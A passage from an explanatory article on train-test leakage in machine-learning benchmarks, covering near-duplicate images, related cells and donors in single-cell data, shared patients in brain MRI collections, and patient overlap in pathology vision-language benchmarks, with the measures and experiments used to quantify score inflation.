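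A likely reason is that many of these photographs have more than one reasonable label. Vasudevan and colleagues had a list of all acceptable labels for 20,000 validation images, which covered 331 of the training copies. Of these, 219 (66 per cent) had a label also acceptable for the validation image. When any acceptable label counted as correct, the original ResNet-50 scored 80.1 per cent on the leaked images instead of 26.9 per cent. Most of its apparent mistakes were therefore answers that a person would accept, and a model could be marked wrong for copying a true label from the training set.

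### Leaks that barely move the score

Kisel and colleagues also looked for near-duplicates by hand and found 269 validation images that matched a training image; one pair shows the same dam from slightly different angles. Most of these had the same label in both sets. Removing them changed accuracy by at most 0.03 points. They are only 0.5 per cent of the validation set, so they could have raised the score of a model with about 86 per cent accuracy by at most 0.08 points.

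In ImageNet's "planetarium" class, 34 of the 50 validation images show the same planetarium in Buenos Aires, which also appears many times in the training set. These are different photographs, so a duplicate search with a strict threshold could miss them, but a network that recognises this one building would classify 68 per cent of the class's validation images correctly. Medical image datasets can have the same problem when different images of one patient appear in both the training and test sets.

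Leaks can also be concentrated in a few classes. *Label-efficient underwater image classification with logistic regression on frozen foundation model embeddings* (2026) audited AQUA20, a set of underwater photographs in 20 categories, and found that 94 of the 1,612 test images (5.8 per cent) had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. The rate was 17.1 per cent for turtles and zero for 14 categories. Deleting the leaked images lowered accuracy by 0.3 points for both classifiers tested but changed macro-F1 by at most 0.06 points. Macro-F1 gives each category equal weight, which is one reason a leak in a few categories may hardly affect it. Five of the matched pairs had conflicting labels, as most of ImageNet's identical pairs do.

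### What withheld near-duplicates are worth

Recent benchmarks can avoid the problem by grouping copies before splitting the data. Lobandi and colleagues did this for E-Waste-Bench, their November 2026 benchmark of data-centre hardware. In the public collections they audited, 42 per cent of the 87,830 images were copies of others in the same collection. Pooling the collections would have added more copies, since three of them were largely versions or re-uploads of one another.

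An early version of the method linked any two product photographs with similar perceptual hashes, and chains of these links merged 76,558 pictures of parts on white backgrounds into one group. The final method compares each image only with the image at the centre of a group, and their hashes must agree on at least 58 of 64 bits. This produced 389,169 groups, the largest with 943 images. The leak rates given earlier, 0 for the grouped split and 0.75 for a random one, are based on these groups.

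Putting the near-duplicates of test images back into the training set barely raised accuracy against human labels, as described earlier. Lobandi and colleagues' separate results for the two parts of the test set help explain why.

| Test images | Accuracy, near-duplicates withheld | Accuracy, near-duplicates in training |
|---|---|---|
| 3,588 with a near-duplicate | 67.3% | 67.6% |
| 6,173 without one | 62.6% | 62.4% |

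The leaked copies raised the score by about 0.1 points. Multiplying the 5.2-point gap in the right-hand column by the leak rate of 0.37 gives an estimate of 1.9 points, but nearly all of that is due to a difference in difficulty. The images with near-duplicates were easier for the model even when it had not seen the near-duplicates.

Copying added so little partly because an AI model produced the training labels, which matched the human labels on only 66 per cent of all test images. If the near-duplicates' labels were about as reliable, copying one would be right about two-thirds of the time, no better than the network's 67.3 per cent accuracy without them.

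The leak rate can therefore be low when the label recovery rate is high, and the reverse. On E-Waste-Bench's grouped split, where the leak rate is 0, a nearest-neighbour classifier using DINOv2 embeddings was right on 63.1 per cent of test images, close to the 65.0 per cent of the best network trained on the benchmark. Among ImageNet's 789 identical images, all of which have leaked, copying the label of the matching training image would be right only 1.4 per cent of the time. Reporting only the leak rate would flag the ImageNet images without showing that their copies lower the score, while reporting only label recovery would make the clean split look suspicious.

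## Related cells on both sides of the split in single-cell biology

Single-cell biologists often know which cells are related, because their records name each cell's donor or because the cells carry a genetic barcode, whereas auditors of photograph collections had to infer which pictures were related from their similarity. The biologists can therefore measure separately how often a test cell has relatives in the training set and how often a similarity search finds them.

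### Why relatives share a label

Single-cell RNA sequencing counts the RNA molecules from each gene in individual cells, producing a table with a row for each cell and a column for each gene. A common task is to use a young cell's row to predict what type it will become.

Sequencing destroys the cell, so nobody can sequence a cell and then watch it develop. Biologists get around this by inserting a random stretch of DNA, a barcode, into each starting cell. Its descendants inherit the barcode and form a clone. In *Single-cell lineage capture across genomic modalities with CellTag-multi*, Jindal, Adil and colleagues (2023) barcoded blood-forming cells from mice, sequenced half of the cells after two and a half days and let the rest grow until day 5. They gave all of a clone's early cells the same label, the most common cell type among its day-5 cells.

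Early cells of one clone, called sisters, have identical labels by construction. The same is true of cells from one donor when the label is a patient's diagnosis, since every cell from a donor with dementia is labelled "dementia". If researchers shuffle cells before splitting them, many test cells will have the same label as a sister or a cell from the same donor in the training set.

### Exposure

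In *Cell-level random splits leak group-owned answers in single-cell benchmarks*, Cang and Sun (2026) define exposure as the share of test cells with at least one relative in the training set. They used K-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into K equal parts, called folds, and tests the model on each fold after training it on the others.

Exposure depends only on K and on the sizes of the clones. Take a test cell from a clone of m cells. Each of its m − 1 sisters lands in the same fold with probability 1/K. The test cell has no relative in training only if all of them do, which happens with probability (1/K)^(m−1), so

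exposure = 1 − K^−(m−1)

For a clone of three cells and five folds, this is 1 − 1/25, or 0.96, the same as for the badger's three frames under an 80/20 split. It is 0 for a cell with no sisters and 0.8 for a cell with one sister. A dataset's exposure is the average over its cells, so if half the cells are in clones of three and the other half have no sisters, the exposure is 0.48.

Cang and Sun checked the formula on three barcoded datasets. It predicted exposures of 0.479, 0.720 and 0.940, and the measured values were 0.483, 0.718 and 0.943. The small differences are unsurprising because the formula assigns each cell to a fold independently, while the real folds have fixed sizes.

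Exposure to leakage depends less on a few very large clones than on how many cells have sisters. The third dataset is more exposed than the second because fewer of its cells lack sisters, even though its largest clone has 39 cells and the second's has 109.

### Finding the relative

A sister in the training set helps a model only if the model can connect it to the test cell. Cang and Sun measure this with retrievability, the share of exposed test cells whose nearest training cell is a sister. They found the nearest cell by straight-line distance after using PCA to reduce the 2,000 most variable genes to 50 numbers per cell.

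Retrievability measures kinship, whereas the label recovery rate measures agreement between labels. In the first dataset, 42 per cent of test cells had no sister in training but had the same label as some training cell, because unrelated clones had reached the same fate. A neighbour from one of those clones would count towards label recovery but not towards retrievability. The Cover–Hart objection, that neighbours often share a label without any leak, therefore doesn't apply to retrievability.

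Cang and Sun's models output a probability for each fate and are scored by their loss. For a cell with a single true fate, the loss is −ln(p) nats, where p is the probability the model gave that fate. A p of 0.50 gives a loss of 0.69 nats and a p of 0.55 gives 0.60, so cutting the loss by 0.1 nats means raising p by about 10 per cent. A lower loss is better, so inflation here is the loss with whole clones held out minus the loss under a random split.

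Of the three datasets, LARRY follows mouse blood-forming cells as they turn into six cell types, and CellTag follows connective-tissue cells as researchers convert them into another type. PC9 follows human lung-cancer cells treated with a drug, and the model predicts what share of each clone's survivors will still be dividing after two weeks.

| Dataset | Cells | Clones | Exposure | Retrievability | Retrievability by chance | Inflation, linear model (nats) |
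|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LARRY | 1,167 | 785 | 0.483 | 0.039 | 0.0017 | 0.011 |
| CellTag | 2,606 | 1,066 | 0.718 | 0.435 | 0.0098 | 0.102 |
| PC9 | 3,280 | 651 | 0.943 | 0.0084 | 0.0029 | 0.0032 |

PC9 has the highest exposure and the lowest inflation. Nearly every test cell has a sister in training, but for 99.2 per cent of them the nearest training cell belongs to another clone. Cang and Sun explain that the drug pushes surviving cells into states that no longer reflect their ancestry. A model that relies on similarity then matches test cells to unrelated cells, whose labels don't help. In CellTag the sisters stay alike, so such a model will often give a test cell its sister's label.

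Multiplying exposure by retrievability gives the share of all test cells that have a sister in training and retrieve one. This share is 31 per cent for CellTag, 1.9 per cent for LARRY and 0.8 per cent for PC9. The three rank in the same order by inflation, whereas exposure alone would put PC9 first.

### How firm is the ranking?

The three datasets ranked in the same order of inflation for all six models that Cang and Sun tried. With a nearest-neighbour classifier, the inflation was 0.241 nats on CellTag, 0.017 on LARRY and 0.006 on PC9. But the models shared the same data, so the six results are not independent, and two random rankings of three datasets agree one time in six. For the linear model, the uncertainty intervals for LARRY and PC9 also include zero.

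One of the six models ignores the genes and always predicts the average fate frequencies in its training data. Its loss on CellTag was still 0.0195 nats lower under the random split, because random folds have a more even mixture of fates. About a fifth of the linear model's inflation on CellTag is therefore an effect of fold composition rather than copying.

CellTag's inflation also comes almost entirely from a few clones. When Cang and Sun left out the 11 largest, which hold 636 cells, the average inflation on the remaining cells was 0.0042 nats, less than LARRY's 0.011. When they gave every clone equal weight, the datasets ranked in the same order, but the range shrank from 32-fold to less than sixfold, with inflation of 0.0062 nats for CellTag, 0.0029 for LARRY and 0.0011 for PC9.

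CellTag's labels are also noisier. More than half of its cells belong to clones whose fate label is based on a single surviving descendant, so a model can learn from a sister cell in the training set which fate happened to be sampled, as well as the clone's real tendency. Cang and Sun refitted the models on the 840 cells whose labels were based on at least three descendants. The inflation fell to 0.057 nats, still about five times that in LARRY.

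### The sister-lookup oracle

To measure how well sisters' labels predict a cell's fate, Cang and Sun built a sister-lookup oracle that uses barcodes and no gene data. If a test cell has a sister in the training set, the oracle copies the sister's label. Otherwise, it predicts the average fate frequencies.

On LARRY under a random split, the oracle, which copies labels from sister cells with the same barcode, had a loss of 0.844 nats. A linear model trained on gene activity and tested on unseen clones did worse, with a loss of 0.914. When whole clones were held out, the oracle had no sister cells to copy from, and its loss rose to 1.379, the same as always predicting the average.

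On the exposed cells alone, the oracle's loss was 0.195 nats. The copied label is exactly right, but the loss isn't zero because many clones produce a mixture of cell types. If a clone's label is 70 per cent one type and 30 per cent another, a perfect prediction of those shares still has some loss.

The oracle is given which cells are sisters, while an ordinary model has to infer this from gene activity. On LARRY, the nearest training cell is a sister for only 3.9 per cent of exposed cells, and the linear model's inflation was only 0.011 nats, even though the sisters' labels would have been useful to copy.

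### Two experiments from one laboratory

Comparisons between datasets can confuse the effects of clone structure with those of laboratory procedure. To address this, Cang and Sun compared two experiments by Jindal and colleagues that used the same protocol, one on blood-forming cells and the other on cells undergoing conversion.

| Experiment | Exposure | Retrievability | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, clones held out |
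|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood formation | 0.325 | 0.021 | 72.5% | 71.9% |
| Conversion | 0.716 | 0.409 | 70.9% | 55.8% |

For blood formation, the random split barely inflated the score, so a model trained on some clones works about as well on new ones. For conversion, accuracy was 15 points lower on new clones.

Cang and Sun then shuffled the fate labels between whole clones, the control described earlier for EEG recordings. In the conversion experiment, accuracy was 55.1 per cent under a random split and 43.9 per cent with clones held out, while always naming the most common fate scored 46.6 per cent. Recognising sister cells can therefore produce a gap of about 11 points between the splits even when the labels have no biological link to the cells. In the blood experiment, accuracy under both splits was at the level of always naming the most common fate.

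### Eighty-five donors

The effect is large enough to change a medical conclusion. Cang and Sun used 400 microglia (brain immune cells) from each of 85 deceased donors in a public atlas, 40 with dementia and 45 without. With that many cells per donor, a random split leaves every test cell with cells from the same donor in training, so exposure is 1. The nearest training cell came from the same donor 43.9 per cent of the time, against about 1.2 per cent by chance.

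A linear model predicted dementia for each cell, and the average of the predictions for a donor's cells determined that donor's classification. Under random splitting, the model classified 74 of the 85 donors correctly, averaged over five repeats. With donors held out, it classified 59 correctly, and the donor-level AUC fell from 0.964 to 0.755. Classifying every donor as healthy would have been correct for 45.

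Scoring each cell separately gave a smaller gap, 0.832 against 0.674. Doctors diagnose people, so the donor-level figures are the relevant ones, and the cell-level figures would understate the problem.

*Leveraging Hamiltonian neural flow for robust single-cell multi-omics integration* reports a milder case in another Alzheimer's dataset. The model had to identify a cell's type and its donor's disease state together, with 16 possible answers. Accuracy was 92.3 per cent when cells were split individually and 87.3 per cent when each donor's cells were kept on the same side of the split. With donors grouped this way, the same model still identified cell type alone 98 per cent of the time, so the hard part was recognising disease state in new donors.

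### Shuffling the diagnoses

New donors may simply be harder to classify, which could explain a gap between the two splits without leakage. Cang and Sun tested this by shuffling the diagnoses between whole donors, as they had shuffled the fates between clones.

Over 20 shuffles, the random split still gave an average donor-level AUC of 0.958. With donors held out, the AUC was 0.493, about chance. When the researchers instead shuffled labels between individual cells, so that cells from the same donor no longer shared a label, both splits gave a cell-level AUC of 0.501.

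A model that learns only to recognise donors can therefore score 0.958 on this benchmark, so the 0.964 reached with the true diagnoses is no evidence that the model had learned anything about dementia. However, its AUC of 0.755 on new donors suggests that it had learned something.

The model recognises donors almost perfectly, even though a cell's nearest neighbour comes from the same donor less than half the time. This is because the donor-level score averages 400 weak single-cell predictions. With shuffled labels, the AUC for single cells was 0.748, but averaging cancels most of the errors.

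Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, used the same shuffle on smartphone tests for Parkinson's disease. They compared the score from the true labels with the scores from many shuffled ones. When voice recordings from 22 people were split at random, the shuffled scores centred on an AUC of 0.95 and the true score fell in the middle of them, so the classifier was mostly recognising voices. For a finger-tapping test, the true score was higher than nearly all the shuffled ones, so the classifier had learned something about the disease as well as about the people.

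The shuffled scores fell as the number of participants rose from 22 to 240. Chaibub Neto and colleagues explain that each person is harder to identify in a larger group. Their larger groups also included people with far fewer recordings, which may have contributed. The paper cites a review in which 28 of 62 diagnostic papers with repeated measurements had split individual recordings at random.

### Labels that belong to the cell

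For the same 85 donors, exposure and retrievability were high but inflation was zero when Cang and Sun asked the model to predict each donor's sex. The model was right for all 85 under both splits, because genes such as *XIST* directly identify female cells. With a reliable signal in each cell, it did not need to recognise the donor. Exposure and retrievability thus indicate how much could leak, but the actual inflation also depends on what the model has to predict.

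Sharing donors between training and test sets can inflate accuracy at naming each cell's type, even though a donor's cells have many different types. Ghenciulescu, Reinders and Mahfouz (2026), in *Donor-specific, but not sex-specific, signatures dominate cell-type classification*, tested a nearest-neighbour classifier on an atlas of lung cells from 107 people. At the finest level of cell types, it was right about 97 per cent of the time when training and test cells came from the same donors, and less than 90 per cent of the time on new donors. Cang and Sun found almost no inflation for eight subtypes of microglia, where overall accuracy differed by less than a point between splits.

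One likely reason is that a lung cell's closest match is a cell of the same type from the same person, so having that person in training makes fine distinctions easier. Some cell types can also come mostly from one donor. One woman supplied over 70 per cent of one type of nasal gland cell. Holding her out removes most of the training examples of that type, so part of the drop would come from a shortage of data rather than leakage. Cang and Sun saw this with a subtype of only 156 microglia, for which the share of cells correctly identified fell from 47 to 19 per cent.

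The lung study also shows how leakage can create a false finding. Ghenciulescu and colleagues varied the proportion of female cells in the training set. When the training and test sets shared donors, raising this proportion lowered accuracy on male cells and raised it on female cells, which looks like sex bias. But the added female cells included cells from women in the test set, and the pattern disappeared when they held donors out.

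Chen, Li and Battle (2026), in *Evaluation design shapes estimates of cross-donor generalization*, also found higher scores under random splits in blood and lung data, and the gap remained after they adjusted for laboratory batch. The gap was generally very small on very easy tasks with kidney, pancreas and blood cells, where scores have little room to rise.

### The representation decides what a model can retrieve

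Retrievability depends on how a dataset is represented. Cang and Sun recomputed it in 96 ways, changing the number of PCA dimensions, the distance, the number of neighbours, the rule for counting a match and the folds. CellTag always leaked the most of the three datasets, but the order of the other two held in only 64 of the 96.

A model's input may contain much less information than the auditor's representation. CellRank, a method for predicting cell fate, summarises each cell as one number, an estimated probability of successful conversion. Cang and Sun gave this number to a logistic regression, which could then learn only whether higher values mean success or failure, so it could not identify sister cells. Measured on 50 PCA dimensions, the dataset had an exposure of 0.940 and a retrievability of 0.443, yet inflation in AUC was between −0.014 and 0.026, depending on how they defined a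 clone. When they gave the same classifier the 50 dimensions, inflation rose to between 0.087 and 0.183.

Donor identity can also remain detectable in more processed representations. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability* (2026) trained classifiers to identify the donor from features describing links between genes. The classifiers reached an AUC of 0.85 to 0.87 among 21 donors of immune cells and 0.94 to 0.96 among four donors of lung cells. An auditor should therefore measure retrievability on the features the model will receive.

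Cang and Sun's free tool, leakcheck, takes those features and a list of each cell's clone or donor. It returns exposure, retrievability, the level expected by chance and the group sizes. It needs neither labels nor a trained model, and the search took about a hundredth of a second on 3,280 cells. It can't predict how many points a score is inflated by, because that also depends on the task, as the donor sex example shows. Cang and Sun add that a small measured gap doesn't justify splitting cells at random when the claim concerns new patients.

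### Lookalike gut samples

Sometimes researchers don't know which samples are related and can judge only by similarity. Zhou, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and mitigating doppelgänger bias in microbiome data*, studied collections of gut bacteria from sick and healthy people. They counted two samples with the same diagnosis as a "doppelgänger pair" if their correlation was higher than the highest correlation between any sick person's sample and any healthy person's. One collection for inflammatory bowel disease had 27 pairs among 1,041 samples, and one for colorectal cancer had 4 among 60.

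They trained a classifier that takes a vote among the five nearest training samples. At first both members of every pair were in the training set. They then split more and more of the pairs between the training and test sets. Accuracy rose from about 30 to 50 per cent for colorectal cancer, from 40 to 70 per cent for infection with the bacterium *Clostridioides difficile*, and from 85 to 95 per cent for inflammatory bowel disease. Two other kinds of classifier showed the same trend.

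Part of this rise follows from how the pairs are defined, because a sample's partner is always more similar to it than any sample with the other diagnosis. If the partner is in training, a classifier that copied the label of the most correlated training sample would always be right. Voting among five neighbours weakens this advantage without removing it. The test set also changed as pairs were divided between training and test, so its difficulty was not constant. For colorectal cancer, accuracy started at 30 per cent, which is worse than a coin toss, and the leak raised it only to the level of guessing.

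It is also unclear whether all these pairs are faults in the data. Zhou and colleagues suggest that inflammation or treatment may make patients' gut bacteria converge, and in the *C. difficile* collection the paired samples were less diverse than the others. If the disease makes patients alike, a new patient would resemble earlier ones too, and a model could legitimately use that resemblance. Zhou and colleagues accept that removing the pairs may discard real biological signal. A correlation alone cannot show whether two samples are related, but a barcode or a donor's name would.

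### What a grouped split costs

Some researchers object to holding out whole people. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* argues that a random split of independent items leaves the training and test sets statistically alike, but a split by person may not, because it depends on a variable connected to the data. The model may then score badly because it has never seen people like those in the test set. Chaibub Neto and colleagues found signs of this when they held people out, and they recommend recruiting more participants. But this mismatch can't explain the scores from shuffled labels, which contain no disease signal for a model to miss.

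The more practical cost is precision. The number of independent groups limits what a test can show, however many cells it includes. Cang and Sun compared the standard error that treats every cell as independent with one that allows for clones. For CellTag, the second was 6.59 times as large. Dividing the number of cells by the square of this ratio gives the effective sample size:

2,606 / 6.59² ≈ 60

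The same calculation gives 331 for PC9's 3,280 cells and 608 for LARRY's 1,167. CellTag is low because a few large clones dominate the average. When Cang and Sun held out whole clones, the fold-to-fold spread of the loss on CellTag rose from 0.021 to 0.135 nats, which is larger than the inflation they were trying to measure. They therefore compared the two splits on the same cells and resampled whole clones to get an interval of 0.023 to 0.219 nats.

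A benchmark with few groups, such as donors, may be unable to rank methods. Muhire (2026), in *Donor-Aware scRNA-seq Benchmarks for IBD Classification*, kept each donor's cells on one side of the split in a study of Crohn's disease, a form of inflammatory bowel disease. In colon samples, one method scored 0.960, varying by 0.055, and a simpler one scored 0.900, varying by 0.100. With at most 34 donors for each region of the gut, no difference between methods reached statistical significance.

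Small groups can also leave a fold with only one class, which makes AUC undefined because there are no examples of the other class to rank against. In the CellRank data, Cang and Sun could compute an AUC for only 3 of 186 tests that each held out a single clone. They recommend pooling predictions from all folds before computing AUC.

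## Shared patients and hospitals in medical-image benchmarks

A brain MRI examination produces many images, called slices. Slices from the same patient usually share a diagnosis, so they can leak labels just as cells from one donor do. Cell datasets usually record the donor, but medical images often lose their patient identifiers when people copy and repackage them. An auditor then has to work out which images came from the same patient before measuring exposure.

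Vangala and colleagues attempted this in October 2026 for public brain-tumour scans, on which published studies routinely report accuracies above 98 per cent. They mainly studied the Nickparvar collection, available on the data-sharing site Kaggle, which has 5,600 training scans and 1,600 test scans in four classes: glioma, meningioma, pituitary tumour and "no tumour". Nickparvar assembled it from three older collections, Figshare, SARTAJ and Br35H.

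### Duplicates, patients and sources

Vangala and colleagues divide the leakage into three layers. The duplicate layer contains test scans that have a nearly identical scan in the training set. The patient layer contains test scans from patients who have another slice in the training set. Because that slice is a different picture, a duplicate search may miss it. The source layer is a property of the whole collection. If the "no tumour" scans come from one place and the tumour scans from others, any trace of a scan's origin helps to predict its label.

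| Collection | Test images | Byte-identical copy in training | Near-twin in training | Patient also in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nickparvar | 1,600 | 0% | 28.8% | 95.5% of 201 traceable |
| SARTAJ | 394 | 22.3% | 65.7% | 100% of 28 traceable |
| Chest X-rays (control) | 624 | 0% | 0% | – |

The collections also overlap with one another. The Nickparvar collection was built partly from SARTAJ and contains 82.9 per cent of SARTAJ's images. A model trained on Nickparvar and given "external validation" on SARTAJ is therefore tested mostly on its own training images. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (Asare, 2026) found that 71.8 per cent of the 5,941 images in BDNeuro-MRI were near-duplicates of Nickparvar images, although BDNeuro-MRI's publishers say the collection comes from a hospital in Bangladesh.

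### Why a perceptual hash failed

The duplicate rates depend on how well the test distinguishes a copy from a scan of someone else's brain. Vangala and colleagues tried a common 64-bit perceptual hash, counting two images as copies if their hashes differed in at most five bits. This flagged 63 per cent of the Nickparvar test scans, but also 93 per cent of the test images in the duplicate-free control, a set of children's chest X-rays. The hash records only the coarse pattern of light and dark, which is nearly the same in any two X-rays taken in the same pose.

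They instead used the pixel correlation described earlier, with a threshold of 0.98. A threshold of 0.90 would have flagged more than half of the brain scans and about half of the X-rays. In *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, the highest correlation among the pairs of Figshare scans from different patients that were examined at full resolution was 0.932, which also supports the higher threshold.

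Matching by hash alone also produced the runaway chains described earlier, which merged 1,500 Nickparvar training images into one group in Asare's first attempt. After a pixel check on each match, the largest group had 64 images.

### Recovering the patients

The original Figshare release has 3,064 slices from only 233 patients and stores a patient identifier with each slice. Vangala and colleagues matched Kaggle images to these slices by pixel correlation and copied the identifiers across. They could trace 201 of the 1,600 Nickparvar test scans, and 192 of those (95.5 per cent) had another slice from the same patient in the training set. This rate applies to about an eighth of the test set and excludes the "no tumour" scans, none of which came from Figshare.

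Asare used a looser hash match to trace 305 test scans and found that 296 (97.0 per cent) came from patients who also had scans in the training set. Asare's counts imply that only 38 of those 296 also had a near-duplicate in training, so a duplicate search would have missed the other 258.

The matching can also fail without raising an error. The Figshare files store their pixels column by column, so a program that reads them row by row gets transposed images that match nothing. The audit would then wrongly report that no patients were shared.

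*Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* found that the original release of this benchmark came with five folds, none of which shared a recorded patient with another. The repackaged Kaggle versions dropped these folds and divide images without regard to patients. Vangala and colleagues write that every published split does this, but the original folds are an exception.

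### Predicting the diagnosis from the file header

To measure the source layer, Vangala and colleagues trained a classifier using only each image file's width, height, aspect ratio, size, colour mode and JPEG compression tables. On the official test split, it separated tumour from "no tumour" with a balanced accuracy of 0.959, where 0.5 is chance. A ResNet-50 trained on the scans themselves reached 0.967, and the best of nine networks reached 0.989.

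On the chest X-rays, the same header test scored 0.992 when Vangala and colleagues cross-validated it within the training set, but 0.496 on the official test set. File properties predicted the label in the training images but not in the test images, whereas in the Nickparvar collection they predicted it in both.

This doesn't prove that the networks use a scan's origin, since they receive pictures resized to a common grid, without file sizes or compression tables. But resizing may not erase the traces of origin. *Label leakage through file headers* (Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi, 2026) reports similar tests on mammograms. In one collection, no image size occurred in both the normal and the suspicious class. Image dimensions alone separated the classes with an AUC of 1.000 in a local copy and 0.979 in the public archive. After every image in the archive was resized to 224 by 224 pixels, four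 simple texture statistics still separated the classes with an AUC of 0.847.

Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it. In another mammogram collection, every image had the same dimensions, so the geometry test necessarily scored 0.5. But the serial number in the patient identifier predicted malignancy with an AUC of 0.993, because the label file lists patients in long runs with the same diagnosis. A network given only the pixels has no access to the serial number, and Toufah and colleagues did not test whether anything in the images varies with it.

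For the brain scans, the source is unlikely to account for all of the networks' success. File headers alone scored only 0.652 on the full four-class task, against 0.950 for the best network. When Asare blanked out everything outside the brain, the networks' accuracy fell by at most 1.3 points. Blanking out the brain instead reduced it to between 26 and 40 per cent, where chance is 25. The networks were mostly using the region inside the skull, although that region can also contain traces of scanning and file conversion, such as sharpness.

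### Why the scores barely moved

Balanced accuracy rose by 0.9 points on average when Vangala and colleagues deleted the 460 leaked test scans. They conclude that severe contamination can be invisible in a benchmark's scores, and that memorised scans did not drive performance.

Another possible explanation is that the best networks had little room to gain. The last column of the table applies the ceiling on inflation given earlier. The ceiling is approximate here because it treats balanced accuracy as plain accuracy.

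| Network | All test scans | Leaked scans removed | Inflation (points) | Largest possible inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 95.0% | 95.0% | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| DenseNet-121 | 94.2% | 94.4% | −0.2 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 87.4% | 89.4% | −2.0 | 3.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 86.2% | 88.2% | −2.0 | 3.4 |
| Small custom network | 58.9% | 62.2% | −3.3 | 10.9 |

The accuracy ceiling can explain the tiny changes at the top of the table, but not the results at the bottom, where the networks had room to improve and did worse on the leaked scans. However, a network that gets only 59 per cent of the test scans right may not have learned its training scans well enough to benefit from the leak. The experiment is a weak test of memorisation because the networks most able to memorise had the least room to improve.

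The other possibility is more serious, because excluding a test scan's near-twin leaves the patient's other slices in the training set. If the traceable scans are typical, most of the 1,140 "clean" tumour and non-tumour scans have other slices from the same patient in training. Vangala and colleagues' comparison would then show only that models do no better on scans with a near-twin in training than on scans with another slice from the same patient there.

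*Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* tested the effect of sibling slices, which come from the same patient, by training four networks under two kinds of split. It used the 3,064 original Figshare scans, which contain no exact duplicates. One kind of split kept each patient in a single fold. The other assigned slices at random, with the same number from each class in each fold, so 224 of the 233 patients had slices in several folds.

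| Network | Balanced accuracy, patients kept together | Balanced accuracy, slices split at random | Inflation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 93.9% | 98.2% | 4.3 |
| MobileNetV2 | 92.5% | 97.1% | 4.6 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 92.5% | 96.7% | 4.2 |
| DenseNet121 | 94.6% | 97.7% | 3.2 |

ResNet50's error rate was 6.1 per cent on new patients but 1.8 per cent under the random split, which therefore hid about 70 per cent of its errors. The average gap between the network's predicted confidence and its accuracy also shrank, from 3.2 points to 0.3, which would make it look more trustworthy than it is. Across repeats with other random splits and training runs, random splitting still inflated the scores of ResNet50 and DenseNet121 by 3.1 to 4.7 points.

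The two splits combine different slices in the training data, so the study also ran a stricter experiment with a fixed test set. It added to the training data either slices from the test patients or the same number of slices with the same diagnoses from other patients. With every eligible test patient exposed, the patients' own slices raised ResNet50's score by 5.9 points in one fold and 0.2 in another. For DenseNet121 the gains were 4.5 and 1.9. Only the 5.9-point gain remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and exposing more patients did not steadily increase the effect. The four gains average 3.1 points, close to the inflation under the random split, but the data are too noisy to estimate the effect precisely.

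Asare's results on the Nickparvar collection also seem to show that leakage inflates scores. Six networks scored between 94.5 and 95.6 per cent on the full test set, but between 90.3 and 91.7 per cent on the 773 scans that had no near-duplicate in the training set and did not come from a patient known to be in it. However, excluding the other scans removed nearly all the Figshare scans, on which every network scored above 98 per cent, and left a higher share from harder sources. One of these was SARTAJ, whose labels are of doubtful quality and on which the networks scored between 80 and 85 per cent. The four-point fall is therefore an unreliable estimate of how much leakage inflated the scores.

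Vangala and colleagues correctly note that a stable score does not show that a benchmark is sound, and that deleting duplicates leaves shared patients in place. But their result is poor evidence that leakage adds nothing to the score. The retraining experiment suggests that shared patients raise the score by about three to five points on the Figshare part of the data.

### Patients and hospitals in pathology slides

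Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue on glass slides, and a whole-slide image is a scan of an entire slide. Vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, can answer questions about these scans. In July 2026, Zhang, Kang and colleagues checked whether the patients in popular tests were also in the models' training data, in *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*.

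They did not need to match images. Most public training sets and tests draw on one repository, The Cancer Genome Atlas, which gives every slide a barcode naming the hospital or laboratory that supplied the tissue, the patient and the slide. Zhang and colleagues compared the barcodes and calculated

patient overlap = (test patients who also appear in training) / (all test patients)

and the same ratio for hospitals. These ratios count groups, whereas exposure counts test items, so a patient with ten test slides counts once.

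WSI-Bench's training set contained 92.3 per cent of the patients in one widely used test, SlideBench, every patient in another, WSI-VQA, and 83.1 per cent of the patients in its own test set. WSI-VQA's own training and test sets shared no patients, but every hospital in the test set also appeared in training. Only one of the eight training sets shared no patients with any of the four tests, and it still included about 11 per cent of the hospitals in three of them.

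### Traces in the embeddings

Whole-slide scans are so large that model builders usually run each one through a fixed encoder once and train the language model on the resulting embeddings. If those embeddings identify the patient or hospital, the language model can learn from that information. Zhang and colleagues tested two encoders on the same 6,756 slides. CONCH embeds small patches, so they averaged the patch embeddings over each slide, while TITAN embeds the whole slide. The table gives the typical cosine similarity between two slides' embeddings.

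| Pair of slides | CONCH | TITAN |
|---|---|---|
| From different hospitals | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| Same hospital, different patients | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Same patient | 0.94 | 0.90 |

A simple classifier trained on the embeddings identified the correct patient for 14.0 per cent of held-out slides with CONCH and 20.3 per cent with TITAN, against about 0.3 per cent by chance. Classifiers that predicted the hospital reached AUCs of 0.955 with CONCH and 0.980 with TITAN.

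The patient result is solid evidence that slides from one person are recognisably alike. The hospital result is harder to interpret because the comparison does not hold the type of cancer constant. If a hospital supplied mostly breast tumours, its slides would resemble one another because of the disease as well as the hospital's stains and scanner. Some of the similarity that Zhang and colleagues attribute to the laboratory may therefore come from the type of cancer.

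### Do the published scores show inflation?

Zhang and colleagues compared the published accuracy of several models on SlideBench with the share of its patients in each model's training data.

| Model | Accuracy on SlideBench | Test patients found in its training data |
|---|---|---|
| MLLM-HWSI | 89.6% | 92.3% |
| WSI-LLaVA | 82.5% | 92.3% |
| SlideChat | 81.2% | 0% |
| PathGen-LLaVA | 46.5% | 94.3% |
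| Quilt-LLaVA | 40.2% | 0% |
| WSI-VQA | 27.6% | 10.4% |

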